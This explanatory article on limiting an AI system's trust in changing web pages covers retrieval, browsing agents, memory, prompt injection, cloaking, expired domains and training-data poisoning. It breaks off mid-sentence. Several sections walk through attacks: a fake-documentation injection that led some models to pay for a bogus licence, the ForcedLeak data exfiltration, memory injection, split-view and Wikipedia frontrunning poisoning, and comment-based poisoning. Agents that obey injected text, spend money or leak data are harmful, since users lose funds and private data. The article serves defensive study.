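# Time-limited and purpose-limited trust in changing web sources for AI systems

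## What an AI system decides when it trusts a web page

Time-limited and purpose-limited trust is a way of deciding how far an AI system may rely on what it finds on the web. The people responsible for the system approve particular content for a stated use, and the approval expires at a set time. This differs from the common practice of approving or rejecting a website once, without reviewing the decision later. The limits are needed because most web pages are volatile sources, meaning that their content, or the party controlling them, can change without notice to those who rely on them. A page that was reliable in March may have different text or a different owner in June.

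These AI systems run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. Web pages reach these systems in four ways.

### Four routes from a page to a system

Developers first train a model by gathering pages in bulk and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the text of those pages well. What the model learned from the pages stays fixed after training, so correcting a page later does not change the model. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that this knowledge can be incomplete, incorrect or out of date, and that further training on new material can degrade the model's existing abilities.

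Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around this by giving the model documents fetched at the time of the question. The operator first splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a search component called a retriever finds the passages that match it, by shared words or similar meaning, and the system gives the model the question and the passages together. Much of the appeal is that the operator can update the collection without changing the model, and Tang and colleagues call RAG the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters lack. But the passages are only as current as the index, so if nobody re-indexes a page copied in spring, the system will still answer from the spring text in autumn.

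Browsing agents also act on web pages. An agent consists of an LLM and a harness, the ordinary program code that carries out the model's choices. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes two usual arrangements. In one, the harness turns the page into text and attaches an identifier to each element, such as a button or a link, and the model gives the identifier of the element to click. In the other, the harness gives the model an image of the page, and the model chooses where on the screen to click or type. Agents often act inside accounts that the user has already logged in to.

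The last route is memory, because some assistants keep notes between sessions and a page read on Monday can affect an answer on Friday. An attacker can plant text in these notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let a malicious website or document write instructions into the app's "Memories". The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

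### Prompt injection

Retrieval, browsing and memory all put a page's text into the model's input, which exposes the model to prompt injection. Prompt injection is text placed in content that an AI system reads, written so that the system will obey it as an instruction. Willison, who coined the term after an older attack on databases, explains the cause in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The user's request and the page's text are joined in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. If a user asks for a summary of a page that contains an order to email private data to a stranger, the model may well send the email.

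*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a 2026 case of the attack on a live website that posed as the documentation of a Python library. Its makers had stuffed it with keywords so that it would rank high in searches for help with installation errors. In off-screen text, repeated in metadata meant for search engines, they told AI agents that clearing an error required buying a $3 licence key, and supplied a payment link. Zscaler then built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of them paid: two Llama 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

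Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in a public web archive and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Many of the instructions were defensive, such as those forbidding AI systems to reuse personal or copyrighted material. The same team had 13 models summarise such pages. Compliance with the instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models given plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Google ran a similar sweep and found mostly pranks and experiments, although detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

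Injected text is rare and usually fails, but neither figure is as reassuring as it looks for an agent that can spend money. The makers of the fake documentation steered it into the searches that a coding agent would run, so such an agent was more likely to find it than a random visitor was. Most of the injections in the archive crudely order a model to drop its task, whereas the licence-key text presented a payment as the next step of the task.

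### Five questions inside one word

Whether to "trust" the fake documentation page sounds like one decision. The word in fact runs together five questions:

1. Who published this?
2. Has anyone altered it?
3. Is it true?
4. Does it still apply?
5. May it tell the system what to do?

Writers on AI security have begun to separate some of these questions. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, distinguishes identity, supporting evidence and permission, and *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) similarly separates claims, credentials and truth. Usage elsewhere is looser. The essay *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, defines integrity to include the accuracy and completeness of data as well as protection from tampering, so the term covers both the second and third questions.

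Whether a page comes from its stated publisher, whether its text has been altered, and whether it is true are separate questions. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published an article on a personal website naming the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place, citing a supposed contest in South Dakota. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating it within 24 hours. The article came from the publisher the site indicated and nobody had tampered with the text, but it was false.

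An accurate statement may no longer apply. Last year's price list accurately records last year's prices, but it is a bad basis for an order today. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) points out that a significant part of the data agents use on websites changes over time, so a statement also has a validity period, the time during which it applies.

A page that is true and current still has no right to give orders. In an experiment by Boots, an AI agent had agreed to help check a document, and a second agent then asked it to release the document externally, which the user had not authorised. In half of the matched runs, the second agent also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to comply. This raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%, while the first agent's handling of the evidence remained sound. The study used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two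 invented tasks, so the percentages will not carry over to stronger systems, but those systems can still judge the facts correctly and get the permission wrong in the same exchange.

The address bar alone doesn't show who published everything on a page. Third parties such as advertisers and embedded services appear on 92% of pages, according to figures Iqbal cites, and the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them. On the pages Iqbal tested, the browser's standard attribution credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Comparing a suspect page with the real site can help. Zscaler's second case was a fake copy of DeBank, a cryptocurrency service. None of the 26 models accepted the copy when they also had the real site's content, but two did without it.

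The questions are partly related. A software vendor sets its own prices, so once a buyer knows that the vendor published a price and that the page is current, there is little doubt that the price is correct. Knowing the source doesn't give the same assurance about the vendor's claim to sell the best product on the market. It also helps very little with the fifth question. In the archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, 80.6% of the injected instructions came from the site's own operator, so even a perfect identity check would have passed those instructions.

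The fifth question has to be answered by some authority outside the page. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant with permission to send a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, and a retrieved document tells the assistant to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task. The directory only identifies the contact the user has already allowed the assistant to send the report to, but copying in Bob would need wider permission, which only the user or someone the user has designated can give. Refusing all instructions from web pages would be simpler, but it would make an agent useless for jobs like following a manual.

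### The trust grant

Once someone has worked through the five questions for a given purpose, they need to record the result. Otherwise, the system will either repeat the work every time or apply the answer to things nobody considered. A trust grant, which is not a standard term, is a decision to let certain content affect a certain use, for a certain time, without further checking. The closest existing concept is Zhou and Zhang's task grant, which delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. A trust grant sets similar conditions on how the agent uses what it reads.

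The record has four parts: the content, the permitted use, the start and end times, and the conditions that end it early. In symbols, a grant is $(C, U, [s, e), R)$, with $C$ the approved content, $U$ the permitted uses, $s$ and $e$ the start and end, and $R$ the events that cancel it. The system may rely on content $c$ for use $u$ at time $t$ only if

$$c \in C, \qquad u \in U, \qquad s \le t < e,$$

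and no event in $R$ has happened by time $t$. Failing any one of these is enough. Failure does not brand the content as bad; it means that the system has to check again, or ask, before relying on it.

Trust expires automatically at time $e$, even if nobody has discovered a problem. Revocation ends it earlier, but only if someone or something notices an event in $R$. Revocation also cannot undo past access. Zhou and Zhang observe that, for permissions in general, withdrawing access blocks future reads but does not delete information the system has already stored or recall what it has already sent.

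Source-level trust, one decision for a whole website or channel, fits the same form. In this grant, $C$ is an entire site, including pages nobody has written yet, and the other three parts are blank. A blank part sets no limit, so the trust covers any use and lasts forever, whatever happens. Search engines are a partial example. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a traditional ranking signal that assigns each site a level of authority based on its category, regardless of the query. A separate signal compares a document's publication date with how recent results for the query need to be, so the signals take some account of time but none of how the document will be used.

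It follows from the fifth question that a page cannot issue its own grant of trust. Some pages already include text meant to establish their own authority. Hidden text on the false DeBank site described it as the "verified, authoritative destination" for the service. Khodayari and colleagues found 541 copies, all on a single host, of an instruction for AI systems to treat the page as authoritative and trust no other source.

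### An assistant that buys software

Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to buy software. The firm needs an accounting program, and the assistant finds a vendor's page that lists a price per user and a one-line command that installs the program. The assistant could use this page in five ways, listed here in order of possible harm.

| Use | What can go wrong if the page is false, outdated or hostile |
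|---|---|
| Open the page | Hostile text reaches the model |
| Report the price | Someone at the firm hears a wrong figure, but can still check it |
| Put the price in an order | The firm commits money on wrong terms |
| Save the price for later | The wrong figure enters later orders, when nobody has the page open |
| Run the installation command | A stranger's code runs with the assistant's access to files and accounts |

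Ranking "save" above "order" is a judgement. A bad saved price can feed many orders before anyone asks where it came from, while a bad order is a single loss that the firm will probably notice on the invoice. For a single very large purchase, the ranking might well be reversed. The top and bottom of the list are less open to argument. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected included 157 meant to make a system run commands, one of which would delete every file on a machine. Honest installation pages also ask readers to run commands, so the request alone does not distinguish an attack from genuine instructions.

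Opening the page is the mildest use only if the system keeps it separate from the other four. In a test that Iqbal recounts, researchers asked Comet, an AI browser, to buy a watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation. The user had requested a purchase, but nothing had established that this shop should receive the money. The four models that paid in Zscaler's test went just as easily from reading documentation to spending money. The code around the model should keep the uses separate, for instance with integrity labels, which record whether an untrusted party could have influenced a piece of data.

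For the accounting program, the firm might start with a narrow grant. It covers the price section of the vendor's page as the assistant fetched it at 10:00 on Monday, and it permits the assistant only to report the price to the office manager. The grant runs until 18:00 that day, or until the assistant learns that the vendor has changed the page, if that happens sooner. At noon the assistant may quote the price without checking the page again, but it may not put the price in an order. On Tuesday it must check the page again before quoting the price. The grant does not cover the installation command a few lines further down the same page.

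## How a page can change after it has been checked

The grant for the accounting program is based on one fetch of the vendor's price section, at 10:00 on Monday. By Tuesday, the same address may no longer give the assistant what somebody checked, for any of four reasons. The vendor may have raised the price. The vendor may have let its domain name lapse, and a stranger may have bought it. If the page accepts comments, an outsider may have posted one. Or the vendor's server may show one price to AI assistants and another to people, in which case the page may not have changed.

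Each change leaves a different trace, so an observer who would catch one may have no chance of catching another.

| Change | Where it shows | What an observer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The owner edits the page | In a comparison with a saved copy | The one edit that matters among many that don't |
| The domain passes to someone else | In the domain's registration record | The address stays the same, and the new owner can copy the old page |
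| An outsider edits a page open to the public | On the page, and in the edit history if the site publishes one | An edit that moderators remove just after someone has copied the page |
| The server shows different visitors different content | In a comparison of visits made under different identities | The whole difference, for anyone who sees only one version |

### Edits by the owner

Owners change their sites constantly, usually for innocent reasons. The best figures come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of how web content can change between its selection for a training dataset and its use. One dataset it examined, LAION-400M, lists about 400 million image addresses with captions. Between the dataset's release in November 2021 and the following April, 175 million of the images changed, and 4.1 million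 of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The test might count a photograph as changed if it had only been saved again at lower quality. The team looked at a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that appeared malicious.

Detecting that an owner has changed a page is much easier than identifying the change that matters. A program that compares whole pages will flag every new banner. The accounting grant works better because it covers only the price section, where almost any change is worth checking.

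### Expired domains

A domain name is in effect leased. If the holder stops paying, the name becomes available for anyone to register.

Many large image datasets used to train AI are only lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage maintainers from publishing the images. LAION-5B has five billion entries, and its images would take up several hundred terabytes. The published list stays the same, but whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides what image it returns. Two teams that use the same list a year apart can therefore train on different images, and both sets may differ from what the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this gap to plant data meant to change how a model behaves.

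To find out how much data was exposed, they looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They classed a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. Across these and three later datasets, the share of data on expired domains ranged from 0.09% for OBELISC, released in 2023, to 6.48% for PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces. The share was generally higher in older datasets, but even a new one can contain expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

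Smaller shares cost much less. At July 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M, and an attack can work with far fewer. In a test on their own machines, the team replaced 1,000 images for each target and trained a model on the altered copy of LAION-400M. The model gave 60% of the target images the wrong label the team had chosen. In a second version of the test, a safety filter classed about 90% of the chosen harmless images as explicit.

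Old lists are dangerous only if people still download from them. The team bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets and logged the requests they received for twelve months from August 2022. The team returned an error for every image, so nobody received altered data. About 15 million requests arrived each month, some of them from ordinary web crawlers. To exclude the crawlers, the team counted a download only if one network address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on the purchased domains, and at least half of that address's requests to those domains were for that dataset. By this strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months, the period for which the paper gives a total.

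The team found no evidence that anyone had done so. They searched CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned images, for domains that had both a new owner and changed images. They found one, where a domain-name speculator was returning an advertisement for every image. A similar search of LAION-400M found nothing malicious. These searches covered only two datasets, and the LAION-400M images dated from no later than August 2022, so the results are weak evidence about other datasets or later years.

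The maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B have since added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of an image file changes. The most popular download tool, img2dataset, can now check these hashes, but the check is optional and rejects images with harmless changes along with hostile ones. MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all published after the paper first circulated, came out without hashes.

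### Trust that outlives its owner

When someone buys an expired domain, existing links, bookmarks and software settings still point to it. In *Domain-Z*, Lever, Walls and colleagues use "residual trust" for the trust that stays attached to a domain name after the party that earned it has gone, and they found that attackers re-register domains to exploit it. *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) includes automated processes, such as system updates, among the parties that trust a domain, and these have no way to notice that a familiar site suddenly seems odd.

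In the first half of 2026, the security company Infoblox saw new registrants take over more than 50,000 expired domains a day under general endings such as .com, nearly a fifth of all the registrations it observed there. A domain's age is therefore weak evidence that its current owner is reliable, since its good record may come from a previous owner.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, left a lapsed domain on the list of trusted addresses used by Agentforce, its product for running AI agents that can look up those records. In July 2025 the security company Noma reported a chain of flaws it named ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could hide instructions in a web form meant for sales enquiries. The agent would follow them along with its legitimate task, retrieve confidential customer data and send it to an outside domain in the form of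 an image.

A security policy limited which domains could receive such data, and it should have stopped this last step. But the policy still listed my-salesforce-cms.com, which Noma said "had expired and become available for purchase", as quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products. Noma's researchers bought the domain for $5, according to the security site BeyondMachines. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had taken back the domain and blocked its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

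Salesforce had trusted the domain to receive data, not to supply facts, so the case differs from a poisoned dataset. But in both cases, someone made the mistake of approving a domain name while its owner was trustworthy and setting no end date for the approval. Prompt injection supplied the instructions, and the outdated approval allowed the data to be sent out.

Approvals of this kind go stale in other systems too, and how often depends heavily on how the system checks them. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) measured how often links to domain names outlast the ownership they were based on. Maven Central, a public store of Java software components, checks once that a developer controls a domain such as example.com, then lets that developer publish under com.example indefinitely. The study found that 15% of its names had outlasted the domain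 ownership. The Ethereum Name Service, which connects names to cryptocurrency wallets, has a similar one-time check, and its figure was 24%. TLS certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the right domain, expire after a set period, and 2.7% of those for newly created domains had outlasted the ownership. The Ethereum service also has a newer method that checks the domain's records at every use, so it leaves no old link behind.

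These rates do not isolate the effect of expiry, because the certificate figure covers only new domains and the systems have different users. But an end date does limit how long a stale certificate can last, and few end sooner, since issuers had revoked only 4.3% of them. Maven Central has no such limit. The researchers found 214 names there under which someone had published software after the matching domain changed hands. Those releases may be innocent, but many build tools download the latest version of a component automatically, so a hostile buyer of a domain could reach programs that depend on the component.

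### Pages that the public can edit

An attacker can edit a Wikipedia page without buying anything. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes, which protects readers of the live site but not developers who train models on a copy. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and publishes periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia for bulk use. If a false edit is on the page when the snapshot program reaches it, that snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer removes it from the live page five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this a frontrunning attack because the edit gets into the snapshot before volunteers undo it.

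The attack depends on timing, which was predictable. When the team studied it, the program copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Wikimedia, which runs the site, published the program's progress live, and the pace varied little between snapshots. The team could usually use the previous snapshot to predict when the program would reach an article to within about 30 minutes.

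An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, while one who edits too early gives volunteers time to undo the change. The team combined the two risks in a lower bound on the share of articles for which a single edit would succeed:

$$\mathcal{A}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\bigl(1-p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}})\bigr)\bigl(1-\mathbb{1}[\hat t_i+a>t_i^{\text{low}}]\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, $\hat t_i$ is the predicted snapshot time for article $i$, and $a$ is an adjustment to that time, so the attacker makes the edit at $\hat t_i+a$. The true snapshot time is unknown but lies between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The first bracket is the probability that nobody reverts the edit before the latest possible snapshot time. The second is 1 if the edit comes no later than the earliest possible snapshot time, and 0 otherwise. The best choice of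 $a$ gives 0.065, or 6.5% of English articles.

The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of those languages were easier targets than English. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so an attacker can predict more precisely when a page will be copied.

The team expects real rates to be lower, since Wikipedia limits how fast one user can edit and bans the network addresses of persistent vandals. They also chose the best value of $a$ with hindsight, though they think an attacker could estimate it well from past snapshots. But the formula could also underestimate the rate, because it allows only one attempt per article and a determined attacker could try again. The team did not test the estimate on the live site because they thought it unethical to make false edits. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged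 the weakness, and the team proposes delaying snapshots or randomising their order.

Wikipedia has since become a much smaller part of training data. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. In Dolma 3, a recent collection for training language models, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). These figures are not directly comparable because one counts words and the other counts documents, but the decline is clear. Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

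Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comment sections, which let outsiders write on thousands of unrelated sites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages. To avoid harming live sites, they replaced the comments in the archived copies with short planted texts and ran the pages through the steps that dataset builders use. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Only 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplied together, these give the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data:

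$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

That is 0.13%, or about one page in 750. Earlier research that Graf and colleagues cite found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model of any size. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to poison 250, which is a lot of spam but possible with automated commenting.

This estimate is probably too high. It counts every page with comments as one where the attacker can post, yet many sites require an account, filter spam or review comments first. The planted text must also change how the trained model behaves. In tests on small models, it shifted the models' preferences between rival companies, but later training to follow instructions removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. The study does show that how an attacker places text on a page matters as much as whether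 they can place it. Advertising networks also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, but that text rarely reaches the training data because the crawler's plain-text copy leaves it out.

Of the four changes, public edits are the easiest to see. Wikipedia lists every edit with its exact time. A site's owner and readers can see a planted comment, but they cannot remove it from a copy that someone has already taken.

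### Different content for different visitors

The other three changes happen over time, so a check made at the moment of use would at least cover the new version. With this fourth kind, two visitors can request the same address at the same moment and receive different pages. A program that fetches a page normally sends a name, called a user agent. A browser might identify itself as Chrome, while the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users sends the name ChatGPT-User. The server can be set up to respond differently depending on this name. In October 2025 the security company SPLX showed on its own test sites that a single rule of this kind was enough to give AI systems altered content. *A Whole New World* (2025) argues that browsing agents also have recognisable technical fingerprints, which a hostile site could use to single them out.

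This practice, known as cloaking, has long been used against search engines, but people who clicked on a search result saw the real page and could notice that it didn't match. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, point out that this check is lost when an AI assistant reads the page and the user sees only the answer.

They also measured how often this happens by fetching pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 under many names, changing only the name between requests. A program calling itself ChatGPT-User got the same content as Chrome on 74% of sites, altered content on 5% and a refusal on 21%.

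Headlines and advertisements change between visits even when the browser is the same, so a simple comparison of two Chrome visits flagged 7.2% of sites, almost as many as a comparison of Chrome with an AI agent. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues placed each set of agent visits between two Chrome visits, with a third Chrome visit at a random point. They counted only differences larger than the page's own variation, which reduced false alarms to 0.9%.

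Most of the remaining 5% is not aimed at AI. A bot with an invented name, which no site could have had a rule for, got altered content on 2.9% of sites. Most sites that refused an imitation of Anthropic's fetcher did so because it couldn't prove its identity. The real fetcher, which uses network addresses that Anthropic publishes, received 77% of the pages that had been refused to the imitation.

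Chen and colleagues found text written for AI and withheld from browsers on only four sites. Two offered documentation for coding agents, one had an introduction for AI readers, and the fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI agents a bank's sponsored text. The count is a minimum because the researchers could not send their own requests from an AI company's addresses, so they would mostly have missed sites that reserve a special version for verified fetchers. They also compared only text, over a single week. In tests with six open-weight models, the share of pages on which the substance of the answers changed was 61 to 78 percentage points higher for shortened pages than for ordinary variation.

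*Time* magazine openly serves AI systems a different version of its pages. In July 2026, Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported that the magazine had begun making text-only copies for them and selling advertising in those copies. The head of the magazine's technology partner, Mobian, argued that influencing ChatGPT could be worth more than influencing one person, because its answers reach so many people.

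Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, tested *Time*'s site and found that it sent a text-only version to agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, but sent Google's and Bing's crawlers the page that people see. About a quarter of the text-only pages that Lane fetched had an advertisement before the article, which made up between 41% and 70% of the document. *Time* labels each advertisement as sponsored and names the advertiser, so an agent that reads the whole page can tell that it contains advertising. But a reader who opens the article in a browser to check an assistant's answer will see neither the advertisement nor the label.

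Lane at first wrongly concluded that *Time* was blocking three AI agents, because the site refused requests sent under their names with the command-line tool curl. When Lane sent the same names from a Python program, the site returned the text-only pages, including advertisements. Lane's best explanation is that the network company in front of the site also checks how a program sets up its encrypted connection, and rejects declared bots whose connections look like a simple script's. Anyone auditing a site from outside can make the same mistake, because the server responds to the auditor's tools as well as to the name they send.

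Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search services fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. That would catch *Time*'s advertisements, but it could miss a site that recognises the AI company's network addresses, since both requests would come from those addresses.

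## Trusting or distrusting whole websites

Checking every page separately takes time and money, and a server can still defeat the checks by showing different visitors different content. Source-level trust avoids most of this work because someone has to judge each website only once. Blanket distrust, which treats everything from an outside channel as suspect no matter who wrote it, takes just as little work.

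### What a publisher's record can predict

Fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post online each day. A list of a few thousand rated sites covers far more, and the rule "use these sites and no others" is easy to understand. The rule makes sense if some publishers consistently do better work than others, and the evidence suggests they do.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that media organisations and fact-checkers had given to news sites. The raters used different criteria, such as accuracy, bias and transparency, yet they largely agreed on which sites were better. Correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The paper also combined ratings into a single score for each of 11,520 sites, from 0 for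 Natural News to 1 for Reuters. The raters may still share a bias, since their agreement does not rule one out.

Turning scores into a list also requires a cut-off, and no single number suits every set. A cut-off of 0.60 would exclude 80% of the sites in one of the six sets and 29% in another, partly because the sets cover different sites.

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) predicted websites' factuality ratings from their individual articles in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*. They had an LLM compare 25,141 articles from 300 sites with search results and class each one as factual, mixed or misleading, without telling it which site the article came from. A simple classifier then used the counts for each site to predict the factuality rating that Media Bias/Fact Check, a ratings organisation, had given the site. It was right for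 90% of sites, though less reliable for the rarer ratings. Accuracy rose to 95% when older articles were given less weight, with an article two years older than the site's newest counting for a third as much as the newest. A site's rating therefore reflects what it publishes, but its older articles are a weaker guide to that rating than its recent ones.

A record of reliability can also help a system choose between conflicting answers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, have a model answer a question separately from each source's documents and then take a weighted vote:

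$$\hat y=\arg\max_u\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=u],\qquad v_i=N\hat w_i-1$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the answer from source $i$, $N$ is the number of sources, and $\hat w_i$ is the source's estimated reliability, meaning the share of its answers that are correct. With three sources of reliability 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the weights are 1.7, 0.2 and 0.2, so the most reliable source outweighs the other two combined. To estimate reliability, the system starts with equal weights and treats the winning answers to a set of test questions as correct. It then scores each source by how often it agrees with those answers, and repeats the process with the new weights. The method beat unweighted voting on simulated sources, but it depends on the majority being right often enough. If most sources repeated a falsehood, a source that answered correctly would get a lower score.

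Limiting a model to one good publisher can help even more. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, had already judged. Open web search helped moderately. Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the models' scores, averaged over its six possible verdicts, by 233%. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, which the researchers also used as the correct answer. The test therefore shows that models can use a good source once they have the right page, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a claim that PolitiFact had never checked.

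The main argument for judging whole sites is still that it takes less work than judging each article. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) calls ratings of individual articles preferable, but notes how hard it is to rate tens of thousands of them by hand. That argument is weaker now that a model can do the rating, as one did for Eldifrawi and colleagues.

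### Scoring source types in AI search

*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the search company Baidu, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Wuhan University, describes how a commercial AI search system uses source-level trust. Government sites get authority level 3, company sites level 2, verified individuals level 1 and other individuals level 0. Government and company pages pass the source check directly. An individual's page passes only if the author's field fully matches the subject of the question and the author's credentials, publishing history and audience look sound. When a question calls for an official source, the system accepts only official ones.

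Each page must also pass two other checks. The system estimates whether the content still applies, and it splits the page into factual claims and searches for outside evidence on each. Every check gives 1 or 0, and the system keeps the page only if

$$\min(W_{\text{source}},\,W_{\text{time}},\,W_{\text{claims}})=1$$

A publisher's good reputation therefore cannot make up for an outdated page or an unsupported claim. The system counts a claim as failed when the evidence for it is insufficient.

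The additional checks on individuals replaced an older method that used only the type of site. Under that method, a doctor answering a question about how often to take ibuprofen could rank below a city health department, even if both were reliable. The change raised the share of useful, trustworthy documents by 2.9 percentage points and the share of answers that passed an automatic evaluation by 5.2 points. The team evaluated its own system and used an LLM for the grading, but human judges also preferred the new answers slightly more often than the old ones.

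The direct pass for companies is harder to defend. The system checks whether a source's field matches the subject only when the source is an individual, so a bank's page about ibuprofen would pass the source check, as would a software vendor's praise for its own product. The claim check would then have to catch any error, but it is known to sometimes count repetition across pages as independent support. For example, many Chinese web pages repeat one another in attributing an opinion about Wuyi University to Zhang Xuefeng, an education adviser, with no verifiable statement behind it.

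### Four premises behind an approved-site list

A simple list of approved sites has no check on time or claims. The argument for relying on it has four premises:

1. Everything on an approved site comes from the publisher that earned the approval.
2. The same publisher will keep control of the site and maintain its standards.
3. A link to the site leads where it appears to lead.
4. A site that is good for one use is good for every use.

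None of the four is reliably true. If they all were, a system could safely use any page on a listed site without checking it.

GitHub hosts software from reputable companies, but it also lets any user post short texts called gists. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the security company used a gist to make a browsing agent state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Putting all of GitHub on a list of trusted sites means trusting that gist too. Comments and advertisements create the same problem on news sites, and some publishers run freelance articles that no editor has reviewed. Staff articles also vary in quality. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, site ratings assume that everything on a site is equally good, and poor sites often reprint accurate agency reports. A list of trusted sites therefore admits some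 bad pages and excludes some good ones.

The lapsed domain on Salesforce's trusted list shows that control of an approved site can change. A publisher can also lower its standards under the same owner, and ratings may be slow to reflect this. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026), a study of news sites linked on Telegram, still used scores that Lin and colleagues published in 2023 to measure reliability. A few outdated scores may do little harm in a study of thousands of sites, but an assistant that relied on them to choose a single source could be badly wrong.

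Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that a link can therefore start on an approved domain and end on an attacker's. A program can prevent this by checking every address along the route, but it may still get a different page from the one someone else approved. For example, Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, redirects AI training crawlers from an outdated page of its developer documentation to a newer one, while people and AI agents who follow the same link still get the old page. The redirect is well meant, but because it stays on Cloudflare's own domain, a list of approved domains would not flag the difference.

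Even a genuine, current and accurate page can be safe for one use and unsafe for another. Suppose the accounting vendor's manual gives the correct command for erasing the program's database before a fresh installation. The assistant can safely quote the command to an office manager who asks how to start again, but if it ran the command while looking for a price, it would destroy the firm's records. Reading from a site also requires different trust from sending data to it. A public forum may be a good place to look up an error message, even though posting customer data there would be a serious mistake.

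The firm could fix its list by approving sections instead of whole sites, setting renewal dates, checking redirects and stating what each entry is for, which would make each entry a trust grant.

### OpenAI's rule for exact addresses

Just requesting a page can leak data, because the server receives the full URL, which websites commonly log, and a URL can contain private information. An attacker might plant an instruction that makes an agent request a page on the attacker's site with the user's email address added to the end of the URL. The user may not notice, because an agent can make such a request simply by loading an image or previewing a link.

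The obvious defence is to let agents open only well-known sites. OpenAI found this inadequate because of redirects, and also because strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them without thinking. The rule it described in January 2026 asks whether the exact address was already public, independently of the user's conversation. It works as follows:

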